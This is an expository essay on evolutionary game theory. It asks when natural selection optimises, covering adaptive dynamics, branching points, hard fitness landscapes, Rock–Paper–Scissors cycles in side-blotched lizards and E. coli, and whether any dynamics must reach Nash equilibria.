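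As in the Hawk–Dove game, that end point is a local optimum for each individual's own payoff but not for the population's mean payoff, which here is as low as it can be.

With only two strategies, selection can still be described as a climb, because there is always some other quantity that it raises. In the Hawk–Dove game, for example, *p* − 2*p*² rises whenever selection changes the share of Hawks *p*, and it peaks at one-quarter Hawks. But this quantity isn't the payoff of any animal or of the group. Its slope is the difference between a Hawk's payoff and a Dove's, so saying that selection maximises it only restates that the strategy with the higher payoff spreads.

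### What Fisher's theorem says about rising fitness

R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) seems to contradict all this. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Since a variance is never negative, many readers took the theorem to mean that selection always raises mean fitness.

In 1972, a year before his paper with Maynard Smith, George Price argued that readers had misunderstood which increase in mean fitness Fisher meant. In Price's reading, Fisher counted only the change caused by shifting gene frequencies while each gene's effect on fitness stays the same. Fisher attributed the rest to the environment, in which he included the other members of the population.

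In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two parts are the two terms of *m*′. Suppose half the population cooperates. Cooperators earn 1.5 and defectors earn 3, so the variance is 0.5625. Fisher's theorem correctly gives this as the rate at which replacing cooperators with defectors raises the mean. But everyone also meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the mean at a rate of 1.3125, so overall the mean falls at a rate of 0.75.

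Price reads Fisher's fundamental theorem as an exact result that needs only very mild assumptions. It is this general because it leaves out any effect selection has on the conditions it is selecting for. Price described selection as always improving a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. In the one-gene case with constant genotype fitnesses, nothing is left out, so the whole change in mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance.

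### Traits that vary by degree

Many traits, such as a frog's calling rate or body size, vary continuously. The usual method for studying them is adaptive dynamics, which follows a population as small mutations replace one another. Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues set out the version that most later work uses in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree* (1998). They assume that individuals reproduce asexually and pass on their trait unchanged, and that mutations are small and so rare that the population settles down before the next one arrives.

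The central quantity is invasion fitness, written *s*(*y*, *x*), which is the growth rate of a rare mutant with trait *y* in a population of residents with trait *x*. A settled resident population neither grows nor shrinks, so *s*(*x*, *x*) = 0. The selection gradient is the slope of invasion fitness at the residents' own trait:

D(*x*) = ∂*s*(*y*, *x*)/∂*y*, taken at *y* = *x*

If D(*x*) is positive, mutants with a slightly larger trait value invade and take over, and if it is negative, mutants with a slightly smaller value do. The population's trait value keeps changing until it comes close to a value *x*\* where the gradient D(*x*\*) is zero.

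A zero gradient could mean a peak or a trough. Let *b* be the second derivative of *s* with respect to the mutant's trait *y*, and *a* the second derivative with respect to the residents' trait *x*, both at *x*\*. Two different conditions matter:

- No nearby mutant can invade *x*\* if *b* < 0, because invasion fitness then has its peak there.
- *x*\* is convergence stable, meaning that selection moves a nearby population towards it by small steps, if *a* > *b*.

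Convergence to *x*\* requires the gradient D to be positive below *x*\* and negative above it, so D must fall as *x* increases. The slope of D is *b* plus the mixed derivative ∂²*s*/∂*x*∂*y*. Because *s*(*x*, *x*) is zero for every *x*, the mixed derivative equals −(*a* + *b*)/2. The slope of D is therefore (*b* − *a*)/2, which is negative when *a* > *b*.

Both conditions can be read off one formula. If we measure traits from *x*\*, then close to it

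*s*(*y*, *x*) ≈ ½(*y* − *x*)(*by* − *ax*)

Neither condition implies the other, so there are four main cases:

| | No nearby mutant can invade (*b* < 0) | Nearby mutants can invade (*b* > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection leads there (*a* > *b*) | End point | Branching point |
| Selection leads away (*a* < *b*) | "Garden of Eden" | Repeller |

Geritz and colleagues distinguish eight cases, because they also ask whether *x*\* could itself invade its neighbours when rare (*a* > 0) and whether two types near *x*\* could coexist (*a* + *b* > 0). This divides the end points into three kinds and the repellers into three. A population can approach one kind of end point only from the side it started on, in smaller and smaller steps. With *b* = −2 and *a* = −1, for example, mutants between 0.05 and 0.1 replace residents at 0.1, but a mutant at the end point, 0, dies out.

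When people say that a trait evolved to its present value, they usually imagine an end point. The other two cases, in which only some of the conditions hold, cause more trouble.

### A stable trait that selection cannot reach

When *b* = −1 and *a* = −2, any mutant does worse if everyone else is at 0, so 0 is an ESS, at least against small mutations. But if everyone is at 0.1, mutants between 0.1 and 0.2 can invade, and the best of them is at 0.15, while a mutant at 0 dies out. Each individual does best by being 1.5 times as far from 0 as everyone else, so a population that starts near 0 evolves away from it.

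This is consistent with the theorem that a strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, because the two results involve different kinds of small disturbance. In the theorem, a few individuals switch to a different strategy while the rest keep theirs, and the few do worse. Here the whole population has shifted slightly, and the best response has shifted further.

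Hofbauer and Sigmund note that theorists call such states "Garden of Eden" configurations, and that "evolutionarily stable" is then a misnomer. If selection worked by small steps from nearby values, it would have moved the trait away from such a state, so a biologist who checked only that the trait value satisfies the ESS conditions might wrongly conclude that selection had produced it.

### Climbing to the bottom

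At a branching point, selection leads a population to the trait value at which its members do worse than any of their near neighbours would. Competition for food is the standard example. Suppose birds differ in beak size *x*, measured from the size that suits the most common seeds. The number of birds with beak size *x* that the seeds could support is

K(*x*) = K₀ exp(−*x*²/2*w*²)

where *w* is the width of the resource distribution. Birds with similar beaks compete more. The effect on a bird of size *y* of one bird of size *x*, relative to that of a bird of its own size, is exp(−(*y* − *x*)²/2*v*²), where *v* is the width of competition. With ordinary logistic growth at a maximum rate *r*, a rare mutant faces K(*x*) residents and its invasion fitness is

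*s*(*y*, *x*) = *r*[1 − exp(−(*y* − *x*)²/2*v*²) K(*x*)/K(*y*)]

The selection gradient is −*rx*/*w*². It always points towards zero, so the population evolves towards the beak size with the most food, whatever the width of competition. At zero the second derivative for mutants is

*b* = *r*(1/*v*² − 1/*w*²)

This is negative if competition is wider than the resource distribution and positive if it is narrower. Here is the invasion fitness of nearby mutants when *r* = 1 and *w* = 2, for narrow competition (*v* = 1) and wide competition (*v* = 3):

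| Residents' beak size | Narrow: 0.1 smaller | Narrow: 0.1 larger | Wide: 0.1 smaller | Wide: 0.1 larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.028 | −0.021 | +0.024 | −0.026 |
| 0.5 | +0.016 | −0.009 | +0.012 | −0.013 |
| 0 | +0.004 | +0.004 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Until the birds get close to zero, the two populations behave in almost the same way. At every step, the successful mutants are fitter than the birds they replace. But as the residents move towards the best food, they also crowd it. When competition is narrow, a bird with a slightly different beak gains more from reduced competition than it loses from having fewer seeds to eat, so at zero both smaller and larger beaks are an improvement.

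The population then splits. Geritz and colleagues show that near a branching point, once two types coexist, only mutants outside the pair can invade, and each invasion eliminates the type in the middle. If the birds have divided into equal groups at −0.5 and 0.5, a mutant at 0.6 grows at a rate of 0.027, one at 0.4 declines at 0.023, and one at 0, where the whole population used to be, declines at 0.065. (In a sexual population, interbreeding can hold the groups together.)

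Whether the birds were at an optimum depends on which quantity we consider. At zero, the population was as large as one with a single beak size could be, but each bird had a worse beak than any slightly different bird would have had, so the population was not at a Nash equilibrium. When competition is narrow, the model does have a Nash equilibrium, in which beak sizes follow a bell curve with variance *w*² − *v*² and every size does equally well. With the numbers above, that equilibrium supports twice as many birds as the single-type population at zero.

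So the direction in which a trait evolved is poor evidence that it ended at the best value for its bearers. Suppose beaks evolved steadily towards the size suited to the most common seeds, and selection favoured each change because it gave access to more food. A biologist would still be wrong to infer that the last birds before the split had the best beaks available.

### When does evolution maximise anything?

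Mean fitness can fall, and individuals can end up at a fitness minimum. *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) gives the exact conditions under which selection does maximise some quantity.

They write the growth rate of a type as ρ(X, E), where X is its trait and E is its environment, including all the other individuals. The residents largely create E themselves. An optimisation principle is a function ψ of the trait alone such that evolution maximises ψ whatever restrictions apply to the available traits. Metz and colleagues proved that such a function exists if and only if there is also a function φ of the environment alone with

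sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

It must be possible to give each trait and each environment a single numerical score, so that whether a type grows depends only on the sum of the two. If this holds, the type with the highest trait score, ψ, grows in any environment where the others only maintain their numbers. Conversely, if evolution always maximises ψ, such scores must exist. To see why, suppose only two traits are available. The trait with the higher ψ must invade the other and resist invasion by it. This fixes the sign of each type's growth rate in the other's environment, and we can then score each environment as minus the ψ of the residents that produce it.

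One of their examples concerns birds that compete for nest sites. Say there are 100 sites, each nesting bird raises four young, and half of all birds survive the winter. Then 250 birds look for a site in spring; 40% get one and the rest leave. A mutant that raises five young multiplies by 0.5 × 6 × 0.4 = 1.2 each year, so it takes over. Once it has, 300 birds compete for the same sites and only a third succeed, so its growth factor falls to 1. Evolution here maximises the number of young per nest and minimises a bird's chance of getting a nest.

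Metz and colleagues prove that evolution maximises some quality of the trait exactly when it also makes the environment as bad as possible, on the scale that matters to the organisms. They call this a "Verelendungs principle", from the German word for impoverishment. For example, when microbes in a vessel all need the same scarce nutrient, the type that can survive on the lowest concentration wins, and it leaves the nutrient at that concentration. Metz and colleagues note that early experiments with algae and other microbes confirmed this.

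The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the condition too. A mutant does better than the residents exactly when it is more likely to defect, so the optimisation principle is the probability of defecting. Evolution can therefore maximise a quantity that is bad for the population.

The Hawk–Dove game fails the condition because Hawks and Doves can each invade the other, so no single scale can rank them. The seed-eating birds also fail it, even when competition is wide and they evolve to the beak size with the most food. If the only beak sizes were −0.5 and 0.6, each could invade the other, even though −0.5 has more food. How numerous a type would be on its own reliably predicts where this population ends up, but not which of two types will win.

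Evolution maximises a type's growth rate or its expected lifetime number of offspring only in special cases, though biologists who study life histories often assume that it maximises one or the other. It maximises growth rate if, for example, crowding adds the same amount to everyone's death rate. It maximises expected lifetime offspring if all the competition takes place in the nursery and the traits in question matter only after that stage.

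Kisdi and Geritz (2016) describe optimisation models as those in which the population affects a single environmental variable, and growth always rises or always falls with that variable. Branching cannot occur in such an environment, because two types can coexist stably only if the environment can vary in at least two independent ways.

Nature may rarely meet these conditions. Metz and colleagues suspect that optimisation appears so often in published models because modellers build them that way. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) write that evolution only rarely optimises, since ecological interactions naturally make a trait's advantage depend on what others do. One can sometimes predict a trait by maximising some quantity, but one has to show that the population meets the conditions for doing so. The proof also assumes that no genetic obstacle permanently prevents the best available type from appearing.

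### Peaks that are too far away

Suppose that none of these problems arises, so the landscape is fixed, no organism's fitness depends on another's, and selection only moves uphill. With finitely many genotypes, the climb must end at a peak. But Artem Kaznatcheev argued in the journal *Genetics* in 2019 that the climb can take too long for the peak to matter. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* says that the structure of the landscape can turn a mountain into a maze.

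Let a genotype be a string of *n* genes with two versions each, 0 or 1, and let a mutation change one gene. If every gene has a version that is better regardless of the others, any uphill route reaches the peak in at most *n* steps. The trouble starts with epistasis, which means that the effect of one gene depends on others. Suppose fitness increases at every step along this sequence:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

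The peak, 100, is a single mutation from the start, but this route visits all eight genotypes. Adding a gene doubles the route's length, because the population can run through the whole sequence, mutate the new gene, and then repeat the sequence in reverse. With 50 genes the route takes over a thousand trillion steps.

A population that always moved to its fittest neighbour would avoid this detour and go straight to the peak. The real question is therefore whether there are landscapes with no good route, or none that selection is likely to find. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, an early version of the argument, gives three results:

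- There are landscapes in which each gene's contribution depends on only two others, but on which every uphill route from some starting genotypes takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*.
- On such landscapes no evolutionary process of any kind can always find a peak in a feasible time, even with sex, large populations or drift across valleys. This one depends on a conjecture in computer science that most researchers believe, namely that some problems of finding a local optimum have no efficient solution.
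- There are landscapes with a single peak and a route of at most *n* steps to it from everywhere, on which a population that takes uphill steps at random will almost certainly wander for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of *n*.

For the results about uphill routes, Kaznatcheev treats the whole population as a single point on the landscape. This is reasonable when beneficial mutations are so rare that each one spreads through the population before the next appears. He also treats fitness as fixed, which he accepts is realistic only over short to moderate periods, because organisms change their own environments. This gives the population even less time to reach a local optimum before the landscape changes.

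These results concern worst cases, so they show that some landscapes are hard, but not that any real one is. The measured landscapes are far too small to settle whether real landscapes are hard. Kaznatcheev cites a survey of 12 experimental studies, half of which covered complete landscapes of just four or five genes or sites. In *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019), Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons acknowledge the limitation of worst-case results and suggest studying less extreme measures of difficulty.

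Another objection is that a population with only tiny improvements left to make is close enough to a local optimum for most purposes, even if it hasn't reached the exact peak. Kaznatcheev answers that on hard landscapes the advantage of the best available mutants shrinks slowly, as a power of time, and that bacteria in long-running experiments show the same pattern. One population of *E. coli* was still becoming fitter after 50,000 generations in a constant environment.

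The bacteria are weak evidence for hard landscapes, though. By one estimate, as few as 100 beneficial mutations spread through the population in the first 20,000 generations. The *E. coli* genome has over four million sites, so even a perfectly smooth landscape could allow a climb of that many steps. As Kaznatcheev says, the bacteria may also be moving from one easily reached peak to the next. Still, they show that a population can be away from a local optimum for a very long time, whatever the reason.

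Later work has tried to distinguish easy landscapes from hard ones by the network of interactions between genes. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons showed that if the network is a tree, with no loops, every uphill route has at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps for *n* genes, or 5,050 for 100 genes. Slightly more complicated networks can be hard. *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (2025) describes landscapes with few interactions on which always moving to the fittest neighbour takes exponentially many steps.

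In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built sparse landscapes on which every uphill route from a certain genotype is exponentially long. Pathwidth measures how tangled a network is. Roughly, it is one less than the number of genes you have to keep track of at once while sweeping from one end of the network to the other, so a simple chain has pathwidth one. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that three is the lowest pathwidth at which all routes can be exponentially long. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) studies when random and steepest climbs both finish quickly on networks where every interaction involves at least one gene from a small set. Landscapes can be hard even if most genes don't interact with each other, so it is more plausible that some real ones are hard, but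 nobody has shown that any is.

Kaznatcheev would like biologists to say that organisms are "adapting to" their environments instead of "adapted for" them. For claims about function, this may concede too much. Even if a population never gets near a fitness peak, each mutation still spread because of something it did, so under the selected-effect theory that effect can be a function. But biologists can no longer infer that no small change would improve a trait from the fact that selection favoured it, even where fitness depends only on the organism's own genes.

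## What happens when a population never settles?

By the folk theorem, if a population starts with every strategy present and converges to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the population will converge. Rock–Paper–Scissors is the simplest game in which it may not, and biologists have found lizards and bacteria that seem to play it.

### One game, three outcomes

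Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper and Rock beats Scissors. Suppose that a win earns 1, a loss costs L and a tie earns nothing. Write *r*, *p* and *s* for the shares of the population that play Rock, Paper and Scissors. The average payoffs are then

- Rock: *s* − L*p*
- Paper: *r* − L*s*
- Scissors: *p* − L*r*

If everyone plays Rock, a Paper mutant does better, and a mutant can invade all-Paper and all-Scissors populations in the same way. When all three shares are one third, each strategy has an average payoff of (1 − L)/3. This even mixture is the game's only Nash equilibrium, however large or small the loss L is.

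To see whether selection leads there, we can follow the product *rps*. It is largest at the even mixture, where it is 1/27, and it falls to zero as any strategy disappears. Its proportional rate of change is the sum of the three strategies' growth rates, which under the replicator equation comes to

(*rps*)′/(*rps*) = ½(1 − L)[(*r* − *p*)² + (*p* − *s*)² + (*s* − *r*)²]

The square bracket is positive everywhere except at the even mixture, so the direction depends only on L. If L is below 1, the product rises and the population spirals in to the even mixture. If L equals 1, the product never changes and the population goes round the same closed loop for ever. If L is above 1, the product falls and the population spirals outwards. Close to the even mixture, the numbers are:

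| Cost of a loss | Time for one turn | Size of a small disturbance after one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 14.5 | 0.3 times the original |
| 1 | 10.9 | unchanged |
| 2 | 7.3 | 3.4 times the original |

The same strategies beat each other in all three cases, but the effect of being common differs. A common strategy mostly meets itself and ties, which earns nothing. When two different strategies meet, they earn (1 − L)/2 on average. If L is below 1, this is better than a tie, so common strategies are at a disadvantage and selection evens out the shares. If L is above 1, a tie is better, so a common strategy has an added advantage before the strategy that beats it spreads.

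The even mixture is therefore an ESS when L is below 1. When L equals 1, it is stable but not asymptotically stable, because nearby populations stay nearby but don't return to it. When L is above 1, it is an unstable Nash equilibrium, and the game has no ESS.

A population that spirals outwards eventually spends nearly all its time close to a state where everyone plays the same strategy. It stays near all-Rock, switches quickly to all-Paper, then to all-Scissors, and so on, and each stay lasts about L times as long as the one before. Under the replicator equation this continues forever, because a strategy's share can keep shrinking without reaching zero. In a real population, the rare strategies would soon die out. If Paper dies out first, Rock then eliminates Scissors, and the population ends as all-Rock. Even when L equals 1, chance moves a finite population from one loop to another and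 nothing brings it back, so it eventually loses a strategy too.

### An average that is an equilibrium

When L equals 1, the population still has one connection with Nash equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff minus the population's mean payoff. The share returns to its starting value after each full loop, so the total change in its logarithm is zero. Each strategy's average payoff over the loop must therefore equal the average of the population's mean payoff.

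With L equal to 1, every win is matched by an equal loss, so the population's mean payoff is always zero. Rock's payoff *s* − *p* therefore averages zero over time, so Scissors and Paper have the same average share. The same holds for the other pairs, so each strategy's share averages one third. These average shares are the Nash equilibrium, although the population never reaches it.

The argument extends beyond Rock–Paper–Scissors because payoffs in these games are linear in the shares. In any of these games, if no strategy's share ever gets close to zero, the average state is a Nash equilibrium, even if the path is very irregular.

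A biologist who pooled decades of counts from such a population could find exactly the equilibrium proportions and wrongly conclude that the animals were playing best responses. When half of them play Rock and a quarter play each of the others, Paper earns 0.25, Rock earns 0 and Scissors loses 0.25, so the three quarters playing Rock or Scissors could do better by switching to Paper. The pooled counts support only the weaker claim that no strategy does better than the others in the long run.

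When L is above 1, even this connection fails, because the average over time never settles either. If L is 2, each stay near a single strategy lasts twice as long as the one before, so by its end the latest stay makes up about half of the total time. At the end of a stay near all-Rock, Rock's average share since the start is about 4/7, while Scissors has 2/7 and Paper 1/7. By the end of the next stay, Paper's average share has risen to about 4/7.

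### Do the lizards really cycle?

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats in the breeding season, and males of each color compete for mates differently (Zimmer 2026). Orange males fight for large territories and guard as many as six females. Blue males guard one or two females on small territories and help each other against orange males. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females that other males are guarding. Orange males take females from blue ones, blue males chase off yellow ones, and yellow males do well against orange ones because orange males have too much territory to watch.

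In 1996, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported on fieldwork from 1990 to 1995. They estimated how well each type did against the others, and found that each could invade one of the others when it was rare but could be invaded by the third when it was common. A model using these estimates predicted oscillations, and the shares of the three colours did oscillate. Orange was the most common for a year or two, then yellow, then blue, then orange again.

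Later work makes it less clear that these lizards would cycle for ever if left alone. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, combined counts of the original population up to 2013 with an experiment on three other rocky outcrops. They released laboratory-bred lizards there, making a different colour gene the most common on each outcrop, and counted the adults every year. They estimated payoffs from how each colour's share changed between generations, rather than from the number of young each male sired, so the estimates also reflect survival.

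They found the same cycle of best responses, but each colour did worst against itself. In the game above, this would correspond to a negative L, where losing to another strategy is better than meeting your own. This pulls the population strongly inwards. With average weather and crowding, the estimates imply that the population would settle at about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow, usually within eight years, even from a fairly extreme starting mix.

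But summer heat and crowding change the payoffs, which changes the equilibrium. In many years, the calculated equilibrium did not include one of the colours. On this account, the lizards are always moving towards an equilibrium that changes before they can reach it. The weather also explains why the four populations, which had started at different points in their cycles, were cycling in sync within about ten generations.

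Both studies assumed that each colour has its own version of a gene. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) found only two versions. All 44 orange males tested had two copies of one version, O, while 42 of 45 blue males had at least one copy of the other, B. Most yellow males also carry B and are genetically like blue ones. Corl and colleagues suggest that a male with B turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Fourteen years of surveys fit this idea, since blue and yellow tended to be common in the same years, when orange was rare.

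The inherited strategies are therefore "orange" and "blue or yellow, depending on circumstances", rather than the three colours. This weakens the earlier payoff estimates, although the observed oscillations still need an explanation. In simulations of 100 lizards over 1,000 generations, a gene version disappeared in 91% of runs under the old three-version model, but in only 3% under the new model when 40% of the males with B became yellow.

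Some variants of the new model settle down and others cycle, one of them every six generations. That is much closer to the roughly five-year cycles in nature than the old model's 44 generations. The lizards are good evidence for frequency-dependent selection in which each colour beats one of the others, but weaker evidence for a population that would never settle in a constant environment. Neither point shows whether each colour has a function.

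### Bacteria that need space

In 2002, Kerr, Riley and colleagues studied three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*. One strain makes colicin, a toxin that kills cells of the second, sensitive strain but not those of the third, resistant strain. Resistant cells outgrow the producers because carrying the toxin genes slows growth. Colicin enters a cell through proteins that also help the cell take up nutrients. Resistance interferes with these proteins, so sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones.

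The outcome depended on how far the bacteria spread and interacted. When they did so over large distances, the community quickly lost its diversity and the resistant strain won, as Toma reported at the time in *The diversity game*. We would expect this if the toxin first kills the sensitive cells and the resistant cells then outgrow the producers. Diversity lasted when the bacteria interacted only locally. A strain that loses in one place can survive in another and return later, which the replicator equation doesn't capture because it assumes that individuals meet at random.

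The all-resistant population isn't a Nash equilibrium of the three-strain game, because sensitive cells would outgrow resistant ones. It stopped changing only because no sensitive cells were left, just as a population of cooperators doesn't change when it contains no defectors.

It is less certain that bacteria play this game in nature. In 2004, Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley reported a similar cycle among *E. coli* strains in the intestines of mice, but not all other researchers were convinced, according to The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors*.

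### Chaos

In continuous time, a single population playing Rock–Paper–Scissors can cycle but can't behave chaotically. The shares of two strategies determine the third, so the population moves in a plane, where its path can't cross itself. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, such a path must approach a rest point, a loop or a chain of rest points connected by other paths.

With more strategies or more roles, the path can be chaotic: tiny differences between two starting populations grow until their histories have nothing in common. Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024), in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, cite work by Sato and colleagues showing that this can happen in Rock–Paper–Scissors if the two players come from separate populations. Numerical studies suggest that chaos is typical of large games, according to Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022),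 in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*.

If generations are separate, two strategies are enough. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable*, study a version of the replicator equation in which a share *x* becomes

*x* + *x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff to strategy 1 − payoff to strategy 2)

in the next generation. Suppose strategy 1 earns 1 against itself and 4 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 7 against strategy 1 and 0 against itself. As in the Hawk–Dove game, each strategy does better when it is rare. The payoff difference is 4 − 10*x*, so the Nash equilibrium is at 40%. But selection overshoots it. The population ends up with about 53% of strategy 1 in one generation, 21% in the next, then 53% again, and it returns to this pattern after small disturbances.

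If we change the 4 to 8 and the 7 to 9, the dynamics become chaotic. Two populations that start with shares differing by one part in a million will typically have unrelated shares after about a dozen generations. This requires very strong selection. With smaller payoff differences, the same equation takes the population to its equilibrium.

### Could some other process always reach equilibrium?

Replacing the replicator equation with another continuous model of change would not guarantee convergence to Nash equilibria. Milionis and colleagues proved that no continuous process converges to them in every game, at least in a demanding sense of "converge". Their result covers processes in which the present state alone determines the next one, without chance, whether time is continuous or moves in steps.

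Their definition of convergence uses an idea from the mathematician Charles Conley. A state is chain recurrent if, for every distance ε, however small, there is a route from the state back to itself that follows the process except for occasional jumps shorter than ε. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with L equal to 1, every state is chain recurrent because it lies on a loop. With L below 1, a population spiralling inwards passes through states that are not chain recurrent, because tiny jumps can't make up for the steady movement towards the centre. Conley showed that every path eventually approaches the chain recurrent states.

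For a process to converge to the Nash equilibria in this sense, its chain recurrent states must be exactly the game's Nash equilibria. Milionis and colleagues found a game where this is impossible, a variant of Rock–Paper–Scissors with two roles and three strategies in each. Its Nash equilibria form a closed loop of six straight segments, but the set of all possible states has no holes. If every state flowed smoothly to the loop, that would be like shrinking a filled disc onto its rim without tearing it, which can't be done. Some states must therefore stay away from the equilibria forever.

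That game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has. But a second result covers a set of games with positive measure, so a game with randomly chosen payoffs has some chance of being in it. This result concerns approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. With payoffs ranging from 0 to 1, in some games no process converges to the approximate equilibria for any ε up to about 0.09.

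Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that the first theorem depends on three assumptions. The game must be degenerate, every equilibrium must be a rest point, and the process must approach connected equilibria without favouring some over others. If every population only has to end at some equilibrium, a trivial process succeeds in every game. It picks one Nash equilibrium and moves every population straight towards it. Biggar and colleagues also describe two families of processes that converge in non-degenerate games. One uses the same straight-line movement, and the other divides the possible states into regions, each with its own equilibrium.

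This is compatible with the result about approximate equilibria. An exact equilibrium is also an approximate one, so a process that reaches exact equilibria also reaches approximate ones. But in those games, the set of its long-run outcomes can't be the whole set of approximate equilibria.

However, both families are hard to compute, even for a single step. An efficient way to find the direction of movement would also efficiently solve problems that most computer scientists think can't be solved efficiently. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every process that converges to Nash equilibria in all games. The conjecture is open, and they show that one common style of proof probably can't settle it.

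Natural selection can act only on present payoffs. In Rock–Paper–Scissors with L equal to 2, a population of 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors would move straight towards the even mixture only if Scissors' share grew the most. But Scissors currently earns −0.7, against −0.4 for Rock and 0.1 for Paper, so selection makes it rarer. The processes that always converge may have to favour strategies that are currently doing badly, so they don't support a biologist's argument that selection must end at an equilibrium.

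Milionis and colleagues point out that some random processes almost certainly reach approximate equilibria, and their theorem doesn't cover such processes.

### Replacing equilibrium with a cycle

Some game theorists think we should stop treating the failure to converge as a defect and instead define a game's solution as whatever the population does in the long run, even if that is a cycle. They often find such solutions using a preference graph, which *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) describes in detail. Each point of the graph is a profile, which assigns one strategy to every role. An arrow joins two profiles if only one player's strategy differs, and it points to the profile where that player earns more.

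A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and in which you can follow arrows from any profile to any other. If the set contains only one profile, that profile is a strict Nash equilibrium. In the Hawk–Dove contest between owners and intruders, for example, the arrows lead away from Hawk–Hawk and Dove–Dove to the two profiles in which one side attacks and the other retreats. Each of these is a sink equilibrium, and they are the two stable outcomes.

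A game that J. S. Jordan published in 1993 shows what happens when the sink is a cycle. To give it a biological form, imagine three species whose members can be active by day (D) or by night (N). Species 1 earns 1 if it avoids species 2 and 0 if it doesn't. Species 2 needs to avoid species 3 in the same way, and species 3 needs to avoid species 1. There are eight profiles. In DDD and NNN everyone earns 0 and any species would gain by switching, so arrows lead out of both and none lead in. In each of the other six profiles, exactly one species would gain by switching:

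NDD → NND → DND → DNN → DDN → NDN → NDD

In NDD, for instance, species 2 and species 3 are both active by day, so species 2 switches to the night, which gives NND. Species 1 now shares the night with species 2, so it switches to the day. The six profiles form a cycle with no way out, so together they are the only sink equilibrium.

The game's only Nash equilibrium has half of each species active by day and half by night. Under the replicator equation, typical populations leave it and approach the cycle. Each species is then almost entirely of one type most of the time, and the populations stay near each profile for about as long as they stayed near the previous two combined. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that any cycle that is a sink equilibrium attracts all nearby populations in this way, whatever the exact payoffs. They also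 give an efficient test for whether any other given cycle is stable.

The species do better on the cycle than at the Nash equilibrium. On the cycle, two of the three earn 1 at almost any time, for an average of 2/3, while at the equilibrium they average 1/2. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier found versions of this game in which the advantage of the cycle is as large as you like. So a population that never settles doesn't necessarily do worse than it would at equilibrium.

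Sink equilibria are appealing because every game has at least one and a computer can find them quickly. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating a game as a map from starting populations to the chances of ending in each sink. But sinks are only a rough guide to what selection does. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) proved that every attractor of the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium, and conjectured that each contains exactly one. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved the conjecture by constructing games with two sinks and only one attractor. Each attractor does contain exactly one sink in some classes of games, including those where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

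The impossibility theorem and these results about sinks all assume a separate population for each role, but the lizards and the bacteria each form a single population, which can behave quite differently. A graph for a single population playing Rock–Paper–Scissors would have arrows from Rock to Paper, from Paper to Scissors and from Scissors to Rock. The graph would be the same for every value of L, although the population settles at the even mixture when L is below 1 and spirals away from it when L is above 1. A graph of pure strategies leaves out less when each role has its own population, because selection can then never bring nearby populations back to a mixed equilibrium.

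### What is a best response on a cycle?

At almost every moment of a cycle, most individuals are not playing a best response to what the others are doing. The concept still applies only if we change what they are responding to. On the closed loops of Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, every strategy is a best response to the population's average over a whole circuit. That describes the long-run success of lineages, but it would be little use to a lizard, which usually lives for only one breeding season.

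With separate generations, the ordinary average no longer matches the Nash equilibrium. In the example that alternates between 53% and 21%, the average share is 37%, but the equilibrium is 40%. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty fix this by multiplying each generation's payoffs by its heterogeneity, which is the chance that two randomly chosen individuals play different strategies. This is about 0.50 in the first generation and 0.33 in the second. Weighting the two shares by heterogeneity gives an average of exactly 40%.

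They use the weighted payoffs to define a counterpart of the ESS for cycles and prove that every asymptotically stable cycle in their two-strategy model satisfies the definition. Dubey and colleagues extend the idea to games with two roles and give another version based on relative entropy.

Payoff differences get more weight in generations when the population is evenly mixed, because selection changes the shares fastest then. But no individual receives the weighted payoff. Saying that the population optimises it mostly restates that the changes over a cycle cancel out, so it gives little support to the idea that the animals are pursuing anything.

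An individual that could respond to the current state of the population would do better than any fixed strategy. On the loops where L equals 1, the population's mean payoff is always zero, but whichever strategy is best at the moment earns more than zero. A mutant that could always identify and play that strategy would spread. Male lizards that become blue or yellow according to circumstances may have a limited form of this ability. When Corl and colleagues let simulated males adjust the proportions of blue and yellow to the current number of orange males, the population of 100 never lost either version of the gene.

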